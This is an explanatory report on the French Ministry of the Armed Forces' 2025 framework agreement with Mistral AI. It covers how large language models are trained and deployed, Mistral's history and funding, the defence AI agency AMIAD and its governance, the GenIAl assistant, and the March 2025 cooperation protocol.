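# The French armed forces' framework agreement with Mistral AI

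## What France agreed with Mistral AI, and the terms needed to follow it

In December 2025 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces awarded a three-year framework agreement to Mistral AI, a Paris company that builds large language models, and announced it on 8 January 2026. The agreement lets the armed forces, the ministry's directorates and some affiliated public bodies use Mistral's models, software and services. AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, directs the arrangement.

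A framework agreement (*accord-cadre*) is a public contract that fixes terms in advance, so that entitled bodies can place orders during its life. The award alone therefore does not show how much anyone has bought. Notification, the formal delivery of the signed contract to the supplier, took place on 16 December, according to Army Recognition's summary of the ministry's press release. Under French law the contract takes effect on that delivery, so a three-year term would end in mid-December 2028.

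Marchandon's Reuters report on the announcement, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, quoted a LinkedIn statement in which Mistral promised to deploy its products "on France's own infrastructure" and to fine-tune models on defence data. Both depend on the fact that a finished model is a file of numbers that one organisation can hand to another.

### How the models work and where they can run

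A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary is to come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The calculation consists mostly of multiplications by a very large set of stored numbers, called weights or parameters.

Training sets the weights. In the first stage, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights slightly each time, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A later stage uses tasks instead of text. *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap* (Deutscher, 2026) describes this stage for what was then Mistral's most capable model. The model attempts a task, which may involve running code in a sealed environment. A second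 AI model analyses the attempt, and the result is used to adjust the weights. Mistral ran tens of thousands of these attempts in parallel, producing 33 billion tokens a day. The whole project used 3,800 Nvidia units, each with two graphics processors.

Inference means running a finished model to get answers. The weights no longer change, and the work needs far less hardware than training, though a large model still needs a lot. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion at a time, because it sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. This reduces the arithmetic, but it saves less memory, according to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026), because the machine must keep the whole model loaded. At one byte per parameter, the file takes up about a terabyte, so an operator has to spread it over several graphics processors, while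 much smaller models fit on one.

An organisation can use a model in two ways. The first is to call it on the developer's servers, sending text over the internet and receiving the answer. The organisation needs little expertise and no hardware of its own, but the text leaves its own systems, and the developer can alter the model or withdraw it. A government with authority over the developer can, in effect, do the same. In June 2026, for example, the United States decided to limit foreign access to two advanced Anthropic models, as Landauro and Howcroft noted in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*.

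The other way is to obtain the model's weights and run them on one's own computers. The text then stays inside the organisation, and the copy keeps working whatever happens to the supplier. But the organisation has to buy processors, employ people who can operate them, and install each new version itself. This is the only option for a classified network with no internet connection. Mistral opened access to Large 4 through its own cloud on 6 October 2026 and set 27 October for publishing the weights.

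An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes under a licence for others to download and run. A company can also deliver unpublished weights to a single customer under contract, so a ministry that runs Mistral's models on its own machines is not necessarily using open-weight ones. Even when developers publish the weights, they seldom publish the training data, so the holder can run and modify the model but could not rebuild it from scratch.

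Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as a navy's maintenance manuals. This changes the model's weights, so the result is a new model, and someone with access to it may be able to recover fragments of the specialised data.

### Mistral AI

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral AI in 2023. Mensch had worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the other two at Meta, according to 24matins' *Mistral AI accélère sur l'IA d'entreprise et la souveraineté européenne* (2026). All three studied at elite French schools. École Polytechnique (2025) counts Mensch and Lample among its graduates, and Lacroix studied at the École Normale Supérieure.

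Mistral has mixed open and closed models from early on. Its first, Mistral 7B, came out in September 2023 with weights free for anyone to use. Mistral Large, released in February 2024, was closed. The company offered it through its own servers and Microsoft's cloud and, for the most sensitive uses, would also deploy it in a customer's own environment, with access to the weights. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, was also closed, and customers could again have it installed on their own machines. The company now presents itself chiefly as a maker of open-weight models, but it has also begun to sell other companies' models. In August 2026 it announced that it would market GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, a decision that Mensch defended as giving customers choice, according to The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Raises €3 Billion at €21 Billion Valuation* (2026). Reuters described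 the ministry's agreement as covering what Mistral itself has developed. On that wording, a resold Chinese model would fall outside the agreement, although the contract's text is not public.

Mistral sells institutions more than models. Its assistant, Vibe, is a chat program that can also carry out longer tasks. It was called Le Chat until 2026 and appears under that name in older documents. A version of Vibe for programmers writes and corrects code. Studio is for building AI agents, programs in which a model takes a series of steps towards a goal, and Forge lets customers train custom models on their own data. Separate models handle speech and document reading, which turns scanned pages into searchable text. Mistral also rents out computing power from its own data centres.

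The last item on the list is the labour of Mistral's engineers, who install systems at the customer's site, adapt models and connect them to existing software. Mensch has described deploying models and agents on customers' own infrastructure as the heart of the business, so the ministry is a fairly typical client in this respect, though it is unusually secretive. The work can go beyond installation. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) lists joint research on robotics, embedded systems and models that handle images as well as text.

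Mistral's funding has grown quickly. Orrick (2026), the company's law firm, puts the seed round of June 2023 at €105 million. Rounds of €385 million and €600 million followed, then €1.7 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of €11.7 billion. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed a further $830 million, VentureBeat reported. On 8 September 2026 it announced its fifth and largest round, €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. The five rounds total about €5.8 billion.

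Revenue figures need more care, because most of them are run rates. PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million* calculates the run rate by multiplying the previous month's sales by twelve. By that measure Mistral was above $400 million in February 2026, up from $20 million a year before, and its chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told Reuters in September that it was on track for $1 billion by the end of the year. Journal du Net's *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros* (2026) instead gives a target of €1 billion in revenue over the 2026 financial year. That target is much harder to reach, since a company whose run rate climbs from $400 million in February to $1 billion in December will book well under a billion over the year. Bergqvist's figure is therefore safer to use. For scale, Journal du Net expected a little over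 25 billion in revenue for OpenAI in the same year.

Any customer with a three-year contract has reason to care whether Mistral will keep training strong models of its own. Doubts surfaced in August 2026, when the company announced new computing capacity meant mainly for inference. After the September funding round, Mensch replied that Mistral would now control about as much computing power as the Chinese laboratories and that it had raised the money to train and scale models. He concedes that the company does not yet have the best language models.

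Foreign investors own part of Mistral. The largest outside shareholder is probably ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips. In the September 2025 round, ASML invested €1.3 billion for about 11 per cent of the company and a seat on its strategic committee, an advisory role (ASML, 2025). A year later it invested another €400 million, which kept its share steady, according to Techzine's *ASML maintains stake in Mistral with 400 million*. Samsung Electronics, the South Korean chip and electronics group, led the 2026 round, but neither company has disclosed how much Samsung invested. Because European investors supplied half of the €3 billion and Samsung had no earlier stake, it can hold no more than about 7 per cent.

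The other lead investors in 2026 were PSG Equity, already a shareholder, and the Scaleup Europe Fund. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission set up the fund, of roughly €5 billion, so that large technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. Mistral's shareholders also include American venture firms such as Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst, the chip designer Nvidia, and Bpifrance, the French public investment bank. The French state is therefore a customer of Mistral and, through Bpifrance, a part-owner.

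Journal du Net reported that European investors held two thirds of Mistral's capital and three quarters of the votes on its board after the 2026 funding round. A year earlier, the company had said that its founders together retained majority control, according to an AFP story in Columbia Gorge News. "Control" in such statements can mean votes rather than shares, and Mistral has not published a full breakdown of either.

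Nearly everyone involved describes the agreement as "sovereign", a word that generally means a state can control a technology and keep it running without a foreign party's consent. *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral AI's statement on the September round, applies the term to data that stays inside the organisation, models that the customer can adapt, private computing power, and systems open to audit. It does not mention chips in that list. Mistral depends heavily on Nvidia for chips, as Techzine notes, and so do most of its competitors. A French ministry running a French model in a French building may therefore control the model, the data and the premises but still depend on an American supplier for its processors.

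### The ministry and the bodies attached to it

The agreement is open to most of the ministry that signed it. The ministry's core is the three armed forces: the Army, the Navy, and the Air and Space Force. The chief of the defence staff commands their operations. The Gendarmerie, a police force with military status, answers to the interior minister for its daily work. The ministry also includes joint services, such as the military health service, and two big civilian-run organisations that appear often in the history of the ministry's AI.

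One is the Direction générale de l'armement, or DGA, the procurement directorate, which runs weapons programmes from specification to delivery and employs many engineers to test what it buys. The other is the Secrétariat général pour l'administration, or SGA, which handles the budget, personnel policy, legal affairs and property. Much of the SGA's work is paperwork like that of any big organisation, and a general-purpose text assistant has obvious uses there that have little to do with combat.

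The DGA also buys a short-range anti-aircraft missile called Mistral, which has no connection with the company. Anyone who searches the ministry's publications for the name will find the missile first. Ministère des Armées' *L'acquisition conjointe de missiles Mistral 3 par la France* (2024), for instance, concerns a joint purchase by France and eight other European countries, led by the DGA. The Navy also has a class of Mistral helicopter carriers. The company, the missile and the ships all share their name with a wind of southern France.

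The affiliated public bodies are legally separate from the ministry but work for it wholly or in part. Reuters named three as examples of those that may use the agreement, so the full list may be longer. The Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) carries out civil nuclear research and also designs France's nuclear warheads. ONERA is the national aerospace research office. SHOM, the Navy's hydrographic service, charts the seabed and coasts. Their documents range from warhead designs, which are among the most secret in the country, to nautical charts, many of which are on public sale. A single contract has to cover this whole range, and the same model may have to run on quite different networks.

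The Ministère des Armées named three AI challenges well before the award, in *L'IA enjeux de défense*, a press kit for the AI summit that Paris hosted in February 2025. It wanted autonomous and controlled access to AI, including the data and the models; computing capacity fit for the most sensitive and classified uses; and an organisation that made the best use of its people and money, with AMIAD to coordinate the work.

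## AMIAD, the defence AI agency created in 2024

AMIAD (*Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense*) began work on 1 May 2024, twenty months before the ministry announced the Mistral agreement. It reports directly to the minister. Its engineers build AI systems for the forces, its buyers deal with companies that sell such systems, and its director gives the ministry's authoritative opinion on technical AI questions.

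### Why the ministry wanted its own agency

In January 2025 the Ministère des Armées put the number of recorded AI uses at more than 400, from bare ideas to systems already in service. AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, told deputies on 29 January 2025 that the total was about the same when he took up his post in early 2024 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025). Neither source gives the number in service, but in the ministry's interview *Bertrand Rondepierre*, he called its earlier ability to put AI into production for weapons systems "quite limited".

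Several services had also launched similar projects, according to Anne Le Hénanff, a deputy who examined defence AI for the Assemblée nationale in October 2024. She found that some risked duplicating Artemis.IA, the ministry's own platform for storing and analysing large volumes of data. Rondepierre, who designed Artemis in 2015, conceded at his hearing that the technology had probably not been ready. A coordination cell in the Defence Innovation Agency (AID), which funds new military technology, organised exchanges between the services and tracked their AI projects until AMIAD took over that task in 2024.

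The ministry was also too dependent on its suppliers. Rondepierre told the deputies that it had leaned towards outsourcing for decades. AMIAD would keep a pool of experts inside the ministry so as not to "rely solely on manufacturers", he said in the interview. He calls this *ré-arsenalisation*, after the state arsenals where France once built its own warships and guns. AMIAD may still pay a partner to build a product or build it jointly, as well as building products itself. He linked joint work to secrecy, because the ministry's data cannot circulate freely.

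Sébastien Lecornu, then the minister, announced the agency at École Polytechnique on 8 March 2024. In his speech to the students, *Ordre du jour* (Lecornu, 2024), he likened it to the Atomic Energy Commission, which de Gaulle founded in 1945 and which began the work that led to France's nuclear deterrent. AMIAD was to give France the same independence from other powers in AI. Lecornu said it would meet some of the forces' needs alone and otherwise produce systems jointly with industry, rather than only write specifications for others to fulfil.

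The ministry usually dates the strategy behind the agency to March 2024, and Le Hénanff dates it to February, while the agency's own rules cite an 18 January ministerial instruction on AI strategy. Most likely the ministry settled the text in January and made it public over the next two months. A decree of 23 April then created AMIAD as a *service à compétence nationale*, a state office with nationwide responsibilities but no legal personality, so the French state is the party to any contract its director signs.

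The strategy includes what the ministry calls "organic" AI, which helps with its own administration of personnel, health, finance and buildings. It also covers AI for operations, which helps headquarters interpret satellite images or plan supplies, where a person has time to consider the result. Embedded AI runs in real time inside equipment, such as a missile's guidance system. Mistral's main products are large language models, which suit office and headquarters work better than missile guidance, so they are relevant to only part of AMIAD's work.

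Much of AMIAD's other work has little to do with text. The agency has worked with the Army's technical section on Proteus, a 20-millimetre anti-aircraft gun fitted with a camera and a computer. The software predicts where a small drone will be when the shell arrives and shows the gunner where to aim. DEMAIA, another AMIAD product, detects enemy vehicles in the video from armoured vehicles' sights and alerts the crew. The agency and the DGA's centre at Bruz also designed a demonstrator that detects drones by their radio emissions and jams them selectively.

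### Sovereignty as mastery

Rondepierre sees sovereignty chiefly as a matter of skills. It "implies mastery of the technologies, through people who also know how to develop them", he said in the Ministère des Armées interview. He thinks it unrealistic for France to produce everything itself. He says the ministry should first master what already exists, so that its own people could do the work if it lost access to a technology. At the hearing, he gave the example that developers might one day stop publishing their models' weights.

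Under this definition, the ministry can buy from a company and remain sovereign if its own staff understand what they have bought and could carry on without the seller. A contract with Mistral is therefore easier to defend than it would be under a stricter test, such as requiring the state to own the models. Rondepierre told the Assemblée nationale that Mistral was attractive because of its French roots and internationally recognised skills. He said the ministry would benefit from its know-how, and Mistral could cite the forces as proof of its seriousness when it approached other clients. He added that few of those clients work on satellite or hyperspectral images, which record many more bands of light than the eye can see. He did not want to turn Mistral into a defence company, because too much specialisation would draw it away from its main business.

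The definition is also convenient because it leaves out the dependence on Nvidia's processors, which Rondepierre acknowledged to the deputies. He also acknowledged that retraining a large language model for defence in a more or less reasonable period would have taken all of the ministry's computing capacity at the time. If Mistral's models became unavailable, AMIAD could therefore more plausibly keep an existing model running and adapt it than build one equal to Mistral's newest. That would still be very useful to a force that had come to rely on such a model, but it would fall well short of Lecornu's comparison with the atomic programme.

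### Sites, staff and director

AMIAD's management and most of its engineers work at its main site in Bruz, near Rennes, in the grounds of DGA Maîtrise de l'information, the procurement directorate's technical centre for information systems. A smaller research hub is on the École Polytechnique campus at Palaiseau, south of Paris. The minister opened it on 4 March 2025, the day AMIAD and Mistral signed a cooperation protocol. The agency also has an office at Balard, the ministry's headquarters in Paris. AASSDN's *Intelligence artificielle : l’IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* reports that a new building later opened at Bruz and that defence AI was designated an essential security interest.

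The research hub is meant to publish at international level and to bring young specialists into the ministry. AMIAD's *Défense et IA* (2024) lists the hub's first doctoral projects, which included detecting faked images and coordinated influence campaigns. In February 2026 the agency agreed to set up a joint robotics laboratory with ENSTA, a state engineering school, according to Theatrum Belli's *Création d’un laboratoire dédié à l’IA et de la robotique*.

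Lecornu promised to recruit 300 engineers and doctoral researchers. The ministry later planned for the whole agency to have 300 staff at the end of 2026, with 250 in the technical part and 50 in research. Three quarters of the jobs are technical, or about 225 specialists. Rondepierre wanted one employee in ten to come from the military, on postings of two or three years. These staff would have operational experience rather than be computer scientists, and would take some knowledge of AI back to their units.

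On 1 January 2025 AMIAD had 105 people at Bruz and expected to reach 115 within months, Rondepierre told the Assemblée nationale. About fifty were existing ministry experts who had been moved to the agency from September 2024, and he put new recruits at fifty to sixty. The plan at the time was for 200 full-time posts during 2025. No later headcount seems to be public, so it is unclear whether AMIAD reached that number. AASSDN's *Innovation : AMIAD, une agence clé pour l’IA de défense* (2026), a ministry profile that an association of French secret service veterans reposted on 1 March 2026, gives 300 only as a target for the end of the year.

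Recruitment had gone better than one might expect of a public body competing with technology companies. Pay scales published by DINUM, the civil administration's digital directorate, gave the agency some latitude, and Rondepierre said that salary was no longer an obstacle to hiring, although he could not match private pay. He offered experiences that companies could not, such as time aboard the *Forbin*, a Navy air-defence frigate. He expected many of his recruits to leave for large companies eventually, and had planned for it.

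Rondepierre, an engineer trained at École Polytechnique, began his career at the DGA and helped the mathematician Cédric Villani prepare the 2018 national AI strategy. He then held management posts in Google's AI research and took part in the merger that created Google DeepMind. He joined the ministry on 1 February 2024, three months before the agency existed. The March 2026 profile still names him as director. In late October 2026 Thierry (2026), in *Un véritable changement de paradigme*, interviewed Alain Droniou, AMIAD's technical sub-director, about the agency's projects. Rondepierre has therefore probably remained in charge, but public sources do not confirm who holds the post in December 2026.

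### What the budget figures measure

The sums quoted for French defence AI range from €2 million to €2 billion because they measure different things. The largest comes from Le Hénanff's report for the Assemblée nationale, according to which the whole ministry plans to spend nearly €2 billion on AI and data from 2024 to 2030. Those years are covered by the current military programming law, which sets out defence spending in advance. The money is for AMIAD, computers, buildings, the ministry's move to cloud computing and AI projects in all the services.

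Rondepierre put the total slightly lower, at €1.8 billion, and said most people misread it. The ministry had decided not to give AMIAD all of the money. Many programmes, including the future autonomous combat drone, stayed with the DGA under their usual managers.

ActuIA's *AMIAD inaugurates its research hub and signs partnership with Mistral AI* gives the agency's budget as €300 million, without specifying a period. Other sources give the same amount as an annual budget. The figure looks very much like the yearly average for the whole ministry (€2 billion over seven years, or about €286 million a year), attributed to the agency by mistake. Another figure, €130 million for 2024, would fit the first year of a programme that was still growing, but it appears in neither Le Hénanff's chapter on AI nor Rondepierre's testimony, and what it covers is uncertain. It is best not to treat it as AMIAD's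 own spending, because the agency existed for only eight months of that year.

The €2 million figure, also from Le Hénanff, is AMIAD's total running budget for 2025. That is less than €20,000 for each of the hundred or so people who worked there at the start of the year, far below an engineer's salary, so it must exclude pay and can hardly include large purchases. A separate part of the defence budget funds Asgard, the ministry's supercomputer. There is no public figure for all the money AMIAD controls, and none of these sums shows what the ministry pays Mistral.

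### Who decides

The agency's internal rules are in the Bulletin officiel des armées' *Instruction relative à l’organisation et au fonctionnement de l’agence ministérielle* (2024), which Rondepierre signed on 4 September. An executive committee chaired by the minister defines the ministry's AI strategy. Its permanent members are the chief of the defence staff, the heads of the DGA and the SGA, and the director general for digital affairs. Rondepierre must account to this committee for the agency's work, so the organisations that AMIAD serves can question him in front of the minister. The ministry's inspectorate, the Contrôle général des armées, receives notice of the meetings and may send a representative.

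AMIAD's management committee, under the director, turns the strategy into objectives. Sub-directorates for forward planning, for products and uses, for technology and for project management sit below the committee, along with a general secretariat and the research hub. The technology sub-directorate has most of the specialists, including four departments of AI engineers, the software developers and the information security experts. Project managers draw teams from these specialists as needed.

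Decisions about which uses to pursue begin in the sub-directorate for products and uses. Its head, who is also the director's deputy for relations with the forces, draws up the product strategy in consultation with the forces, the DGA and the SGA. Every three months he brings together all the ministry's services to coordinate their AI work, and his staff keep a record of who is doing what. Product managers stay in touch with the users between meetings.

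Each large service needs someone to represent it on AI matters. At the SGA, this is the head of a data and AI centre. The Ministère des Armées job description *Adjoint chef du centre d’expertise données et IA* makes that person responsible for writing the SGA's AI strategy, within the ministry's, and for representing the SGA on the AI committees.

The rules require consultation but do not give the forces, the DGA or the SGA a vote inside the agency. Rondepierre told the Assemblée nationale that he was free to choose what he considered useful and necessary, but that he talked regularly with the heads of all the big services, combined their needs into a roadmap for each field, and left them room to develop tools from their own data. He compared this to a balancing act. The forces were his final customers, and they came to AMIAD with the problems too hard to solve alone.

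AMIAD has less power over the rest of the ministry than some official wording suggests. According to the January 2025 press kit, the agency supervises all the ministry's projects involving AI. Le Hénanff described AMIAD as bringing initiatives together and serving as a technical reference, without interfering much in other services' choices. She thought this left too much unclear. The agency had to work alongside the AID, the DGA's centre at Bruz, and the ministry's digital policy, network and software bodies. In her Assemblée nationale report, she urged the ministry to give AMIAD strong powers so that it did not become just another office to consult.

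In January 2025 the ministry was planning a digital commissariat to bring several of those bodies together. Rondepierre said that AMIAD would eventually join it and that a merger might be considered from the end of 2026. He welcomed the prospect because someone else would then run the hosting and the networks, and he expected to keep reporting to the minister.

### What steering the Mistral agreement can involve

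The ministry's announcement, as Army Recognition summarised it, does not define how AMIAD will steer the agreement. The September 2024 instruction sets out AMIAD's general powers, which give a fair idea of what steering could involve, but it predates the agreement by fifteen months and does not mention Mistral.

Choosing how the agreement is used is the most obvious part of AMIAD's role. The agency already has a process for collecting and comparing requests and setting priorities among its own products. It is not publicly known whether an army staff or a public body such as ONERA must go through that process before using the agreement. Requiring this in every case would prevent the duplication Le Hénanff complained of, but would also make a small agency the bottleneck for a very large ministry.

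It is less clear how far AMIAD controls orders. Its director can sign defence contracts, so he has the authority to sign an agreement of this kind and orders under it. He also chairs the committees that examine defence contracts, and AMIAD's purchasing unit can run its own tenders or follow those that the DGA runs for it. However, the affiliated bodies are legally separate, so they may well place orders in their own name, and no published rule requires AMIAD's approval.

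The documents are more helpful on technical integration. The instruction makes the project management sub-directorate responsible for putting AI products into service inside and outside the agency, and for organising the work of suppliers, subcontractors and integrators. Other AMIAD engineers provide the computers and storage on which the products run. Installing Mistral's software on a ministry network would fall within these duties. AMIAD would probably do this with the DIRISI, the joint directorate that operates the forces' networks. Rondepierre said he worked with the DIRISI on infrastructure.

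AMIAD also evaluates outside products, using methods set by its unit for quality, certification and data, and may label or certify defence AI. Eleven months before the award, Rondepierre told the Assemblée nationale that when the ministry uses outside tools, his staff normally audit their security and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, to establish what is inside them. No AMIAD evaluation of Mistral's models appears to be public, and any that covers classified uses would presumably stay secret.

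Security approval, *homologation* in French, is the formal decision that a system may operate with data of a given sensitivity. Rondepierre counted it among the ministry-wide problems that the agency takes on. The instruction assigns security experts to AMIAD's products and to reforming the ministry's security procedures for AI, but it does not give the director the authority to grant approval. AMIAD can prepare the case for using Mistral's software on a secret network, but someone else may have to accept the risk.

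### One agency, several roles

AMIAD's director runs the teams that build AI products, signs contracts with the companies that sell them, and gives the official technical opinion on both. The agency may therefore be lenient with its own work, or with a supplier it has publicly supported. If a Mistral model performed badly on a military task, AMIAD would have to report a failure in an arrangement it steers. The risk is greater because, under the Bulletin officiel des armées text, the unit that checks whether AMIAD's products satisfy requirements reports to the sub-director for project management, whose duties include meeting deadlines.

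AMIAD is not an independent regulator. Rondepierre told the deputies that he advised on regulation and that his agency did not write the ministry's AI ethics. The ministry has an ethics committee for that, and the military command remains responsible for the use of a system. When the deputy Sébastien Saint-Pasteur asked whether the committee was enough when the technology was changing so fast, Rondepierre doubted that it was his place to answer. He promised that if deputies asked about a particular system, he could show them concrete evidence of how his staff had applied the ethical rules.

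His first argument for keeping the roles together was that the ministry cannot be competent in digital matters without experts who can make AI products. Those experts can also examine a supplier's work, so the ministry doesn't have to take the supplier's word. The argument is especially strong for language models, because their faults seldom show in a specification and often emerge only when someone who knows the technique tries to provoke them.

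He also wants the engineers who design a system to work more closely with the forces that use it. Questions about command and proper use then come up while the design can still change, whereas a separate inspector would encounter them only at the end. He thinks commanders would refuse a tool they could not control, so AMIAD has a practical reason to resolve these questions well.

He said that if a company offers the right quality at the right price and in time, he has no reason to have his own staff develop the product, but that otherwise they can. The option to develop products in-house strengthens the ministry's negotiating position, though less with Mistral than with most suppliers, because AMIAD could not readily train a comparable model.

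Rondepierre makes a good case for employing engineers who can build, but this does not justify having the people who evaluate a product answer to the people who deliver it. The ministry could keep the same skills in-house and have the evaluators report to, for instance, the executive committee. It is normal in French defence for one body to both buy and test products, as the DGA has long done. But AMIAD also makes products, so it has its own work to defend.

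A planned centre in Rennes may provide some outside expertise on evaluation. Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l’IA de défense* (2026) reports that the ministry announced the International Center for Artificial Intelligence in Defence on 12 November 2026, with opening due in the summer of 2027. France first conceived it as a NATO centre of excellence, but went ahead alone because the alliance had frozen the creation of new ones. By November, six allied countries had shown interest, but none had formally committed. The centre will have at least 34 staff, half of them French. It will work on common methods for evaluating military AI and will not develop AI services for the forces, while AMIAD continues to develop and deploy systems. Shared methods would make it harder for any one agency to set a test that its own products are sure to pass, but AMIAD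 would still apply them to Mistral's models in France.

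## From the ministry's first tools to a contract with Mistral, 2024 to 2025

The ministry had its own text assistant before it signed anything with Mistral. GenIAl is a set of AI services on Intradef, the ministry's internal network, and staff gained access to it in stages from December 2024. The name is a pun on *génial*, French for "brilliant", and *IA*, the French abbreviation for AI. Its final lower-case L is sometimes misread as a capital I in English texts.

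### GenIAl, an assistant on the internal network

The SGA's data and AI centre began developing the platform in 2022, and the defence staff sponsored the project, according to the Ministère des Armées' *GenIAl.intradef* (2025). Several other bodies, including the DIRISI and AMIAD, helped put it into service. AMIAD did not exist for the first two years of the work, but Rondepierre told the Assemblée nationale in January 2025 that "we" had delivered a ministry chatbot the year before. Both accounts can be true, because AMIAD produced the chat model and the SGA built the platform around it.

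In a press release of 12 February 2025, the Ministère des Armées (2025) listed the first functions of GenIAl, all of them office tasks. A chat program answers questions and helps to draft texts, and a summariser extracts the main points of a document in a format the user can adjust. GenIAl also translates messages and documents, transcribes recordings and turns pictures of text into text files. Guillaume Vimont, who headed the SGA centre, said the tool would not replace people and that staff would still make their own decisions. Olivier Aguillon, who ran an AI laboratory for the defence staff, wanted officers to spend the time saved on the parts of staff work that need the most thought.

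The ministry did not name the model behind the chat program, but called it *coloré*, or tinted, meaning that AMIAD had adapted it to the ministry's vocabulary. AMIAD almost certainly started from an existing open-weight model, since Rondepierre had said that retraining a large model would take all of the ministry's computing capacity. The base could have been one of Mistral's models, several of which anyone could download by then, but it could equally have been American. Rondepierre acknowledged at the same hearing that the ministry still had to rely on technology controlled by foreign private companies. *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, mentions GenIAl straight after noting France's preference for Mistral's models, but does not state that the platform ran on them.

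The ministry called GenIAl "secure and sovereign", which fairly describes the network and the data. GenIAl ran on a private cloud inside Intradef, on the Artemis.IA platform and on processors the ministry had installed there, so a user's text did not have to leave the ministry. Whether the model was also sovereign depends on where it came from.

GenIAl had passed 100,000 users by April 2026, according to an RSIS commentary. That is a large number for a tool open for about sixteen months, but the commentary does not define a user, so the total may include people who tried the chat program once. The figure also dates from after the Mistral award, so it does not show how heavily staff used GenIAl when the ministry was deciding what to buy.

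The ministry already planned to extend GenIAl by connecting it to the specialised software that different services use, and it had raised the possibility of a separate assistant for each occupation. This work takes more than one adapted chat model and is close to what Mistral sells to companies. The ministry has not said that these plans led it to Mistral, although they would have been a sensible reason to look for a supplier.

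### The Paris summit and the Helsing partnership

France hosted the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with 92 nations due to attend. The ministry held its own conferences on defence AI alongside the summit, as it announced in *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA* (Ministère des Armées, 2025). Lecornu opened the conferences on the first day and said he wanted France to take the lead in AI in Europe. The press release on GenIAl came out the day after the summit closed.

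At the summit, Mistral announced a partnership with Helsing, a German defence technology company. The Next Web (2025) reported that Helsing was founded in 2021 and was valued at €5 billion in 2024, almost as much as Mistral at the time. Its products include electronic warfare software for the Eurofighter and strike drones that Ukraine has used. The two companies agreed to develop vision-language-action models together.

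A vision-language-action model takes in text and images, with the images usually coming from a camera on a machine. Its output includes actions, such as changing course or moving a robot's arm. Developers train it partly on recordings of machines carrying out tasks, so it learns which movements go with which scene and instruction. In principle, an operator could tell a drone in plain words to search the edge of a wood, and the drone could do so and describe what it found. Helsing (2025) said the models would help military equipment understand its surroundings and communicate naturally with operators, and would allow faster, more reliable decisions.

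The announcement included no price, timetable or customer. In November 2025, Mistral AI said in *KI für Deutschland* (2025) that it was accelerating the work. Its *Helsing develops next-generation AI systems for European defense* (2026), published the following April, repeats the original announcement's aims and does not name a finished system. It is therefore hard to tell how far the two companies have got.

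The French ministry was not a party to this partnership. Less than two weeks earlier, Rondepierre had told deputies that he did not want to turn Mistral into a defence company. Mistral was now choosing to take on military work, with a partner that works only on defence.

### The protocol of 4 March 2025

AMIAD and Mistral were already working together, or at least planning to, before they publicly signed any agreement. At the January hearing, the deputy Emmanuelle Hoffman noted that the minister had announced the collaboration, and Rondepierre spoke of the partnership as already established.

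The signing was on the evening of 4 March, at the opening of AMIAD's research hub in Palaiseau. The programme in the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration du pôle recherche de l'AMIAD par Sébastien Lecornu, ministre des Armées* (2025) allowed five minutes for it, between the minister's speech and the unveiling of a plaque. Rondepierre signed for AMIAD, and Guillaume Lample, Mistral's co-founder and chief scientist, for the company.

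The ministry described the purpose as a *rapprochement stratégique*, meaning closer, long-term ties between the two sides. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025), they had begun this process, and their "future partnership" was meant to secure the leadership and technological sovereignty of French defence. The word "future" is hard to reconcile with what Rondepierre had told the deputies five weeks earlier. Most likely, the two sides had agreed in principle by January but still had to settle what they would do.

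The partnership was to have two parts. The first was research on four themes:

- multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text;
- robotics;
- automation;
- embedded models, which run inside equipment and can work without a connection to a data centre.

Mistral's page on the collaboration, published in April 2026, has nearly the same list, so the themes date from the day of the signing, not from the later contract. The only difference is that Mistral writes "embedded systems" where the ministry wrote "embedded models", which may just be loose translation.

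These themes have much in common with the Helsing project. A vision-language-action model is a multimodal model for controlling robots, and a drone that loses its radio link to jamming would need the model on board. The ministry's release does not mention Helsing, and it is unclear whether Mistral's researchers could use the same work for both partners. The ministry also had its own reasons to be interested in robots, as Lecornu announced the same evening that AMIAD would develop autonomous robots that operate as a pack. This is probably the project that RSIS calls Pendragon, which aims to create a combat unit of them.

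The second part was the "industrialisation" of certain products for French defence. The ministry did not specify which products. In software, industrialisation generally means turning a prototype into a product that many people can use, with documentation, security checks, updates and technical support. The December 2025 agreement, which covers models, software and services, is much closer to this part than to the research.

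### Why a protocol is not a purchase

A *protocole d'accord* is a memorandum of understanding, in which two parties record what they intend to do together. It normally contains no order, price or delivery date, so the company cannot bill for anything under it. In French law, a public contract is an agreement by which a public body obtains works, supplies or services that it needs and gives something of value in return, usually money. Whether a protocol is binding depends on its content rather than its title, so one with firm promises could still bind the parties. The text of this one is not public, but nothing in the ministry's description suggests that it committed the state to buy anything.

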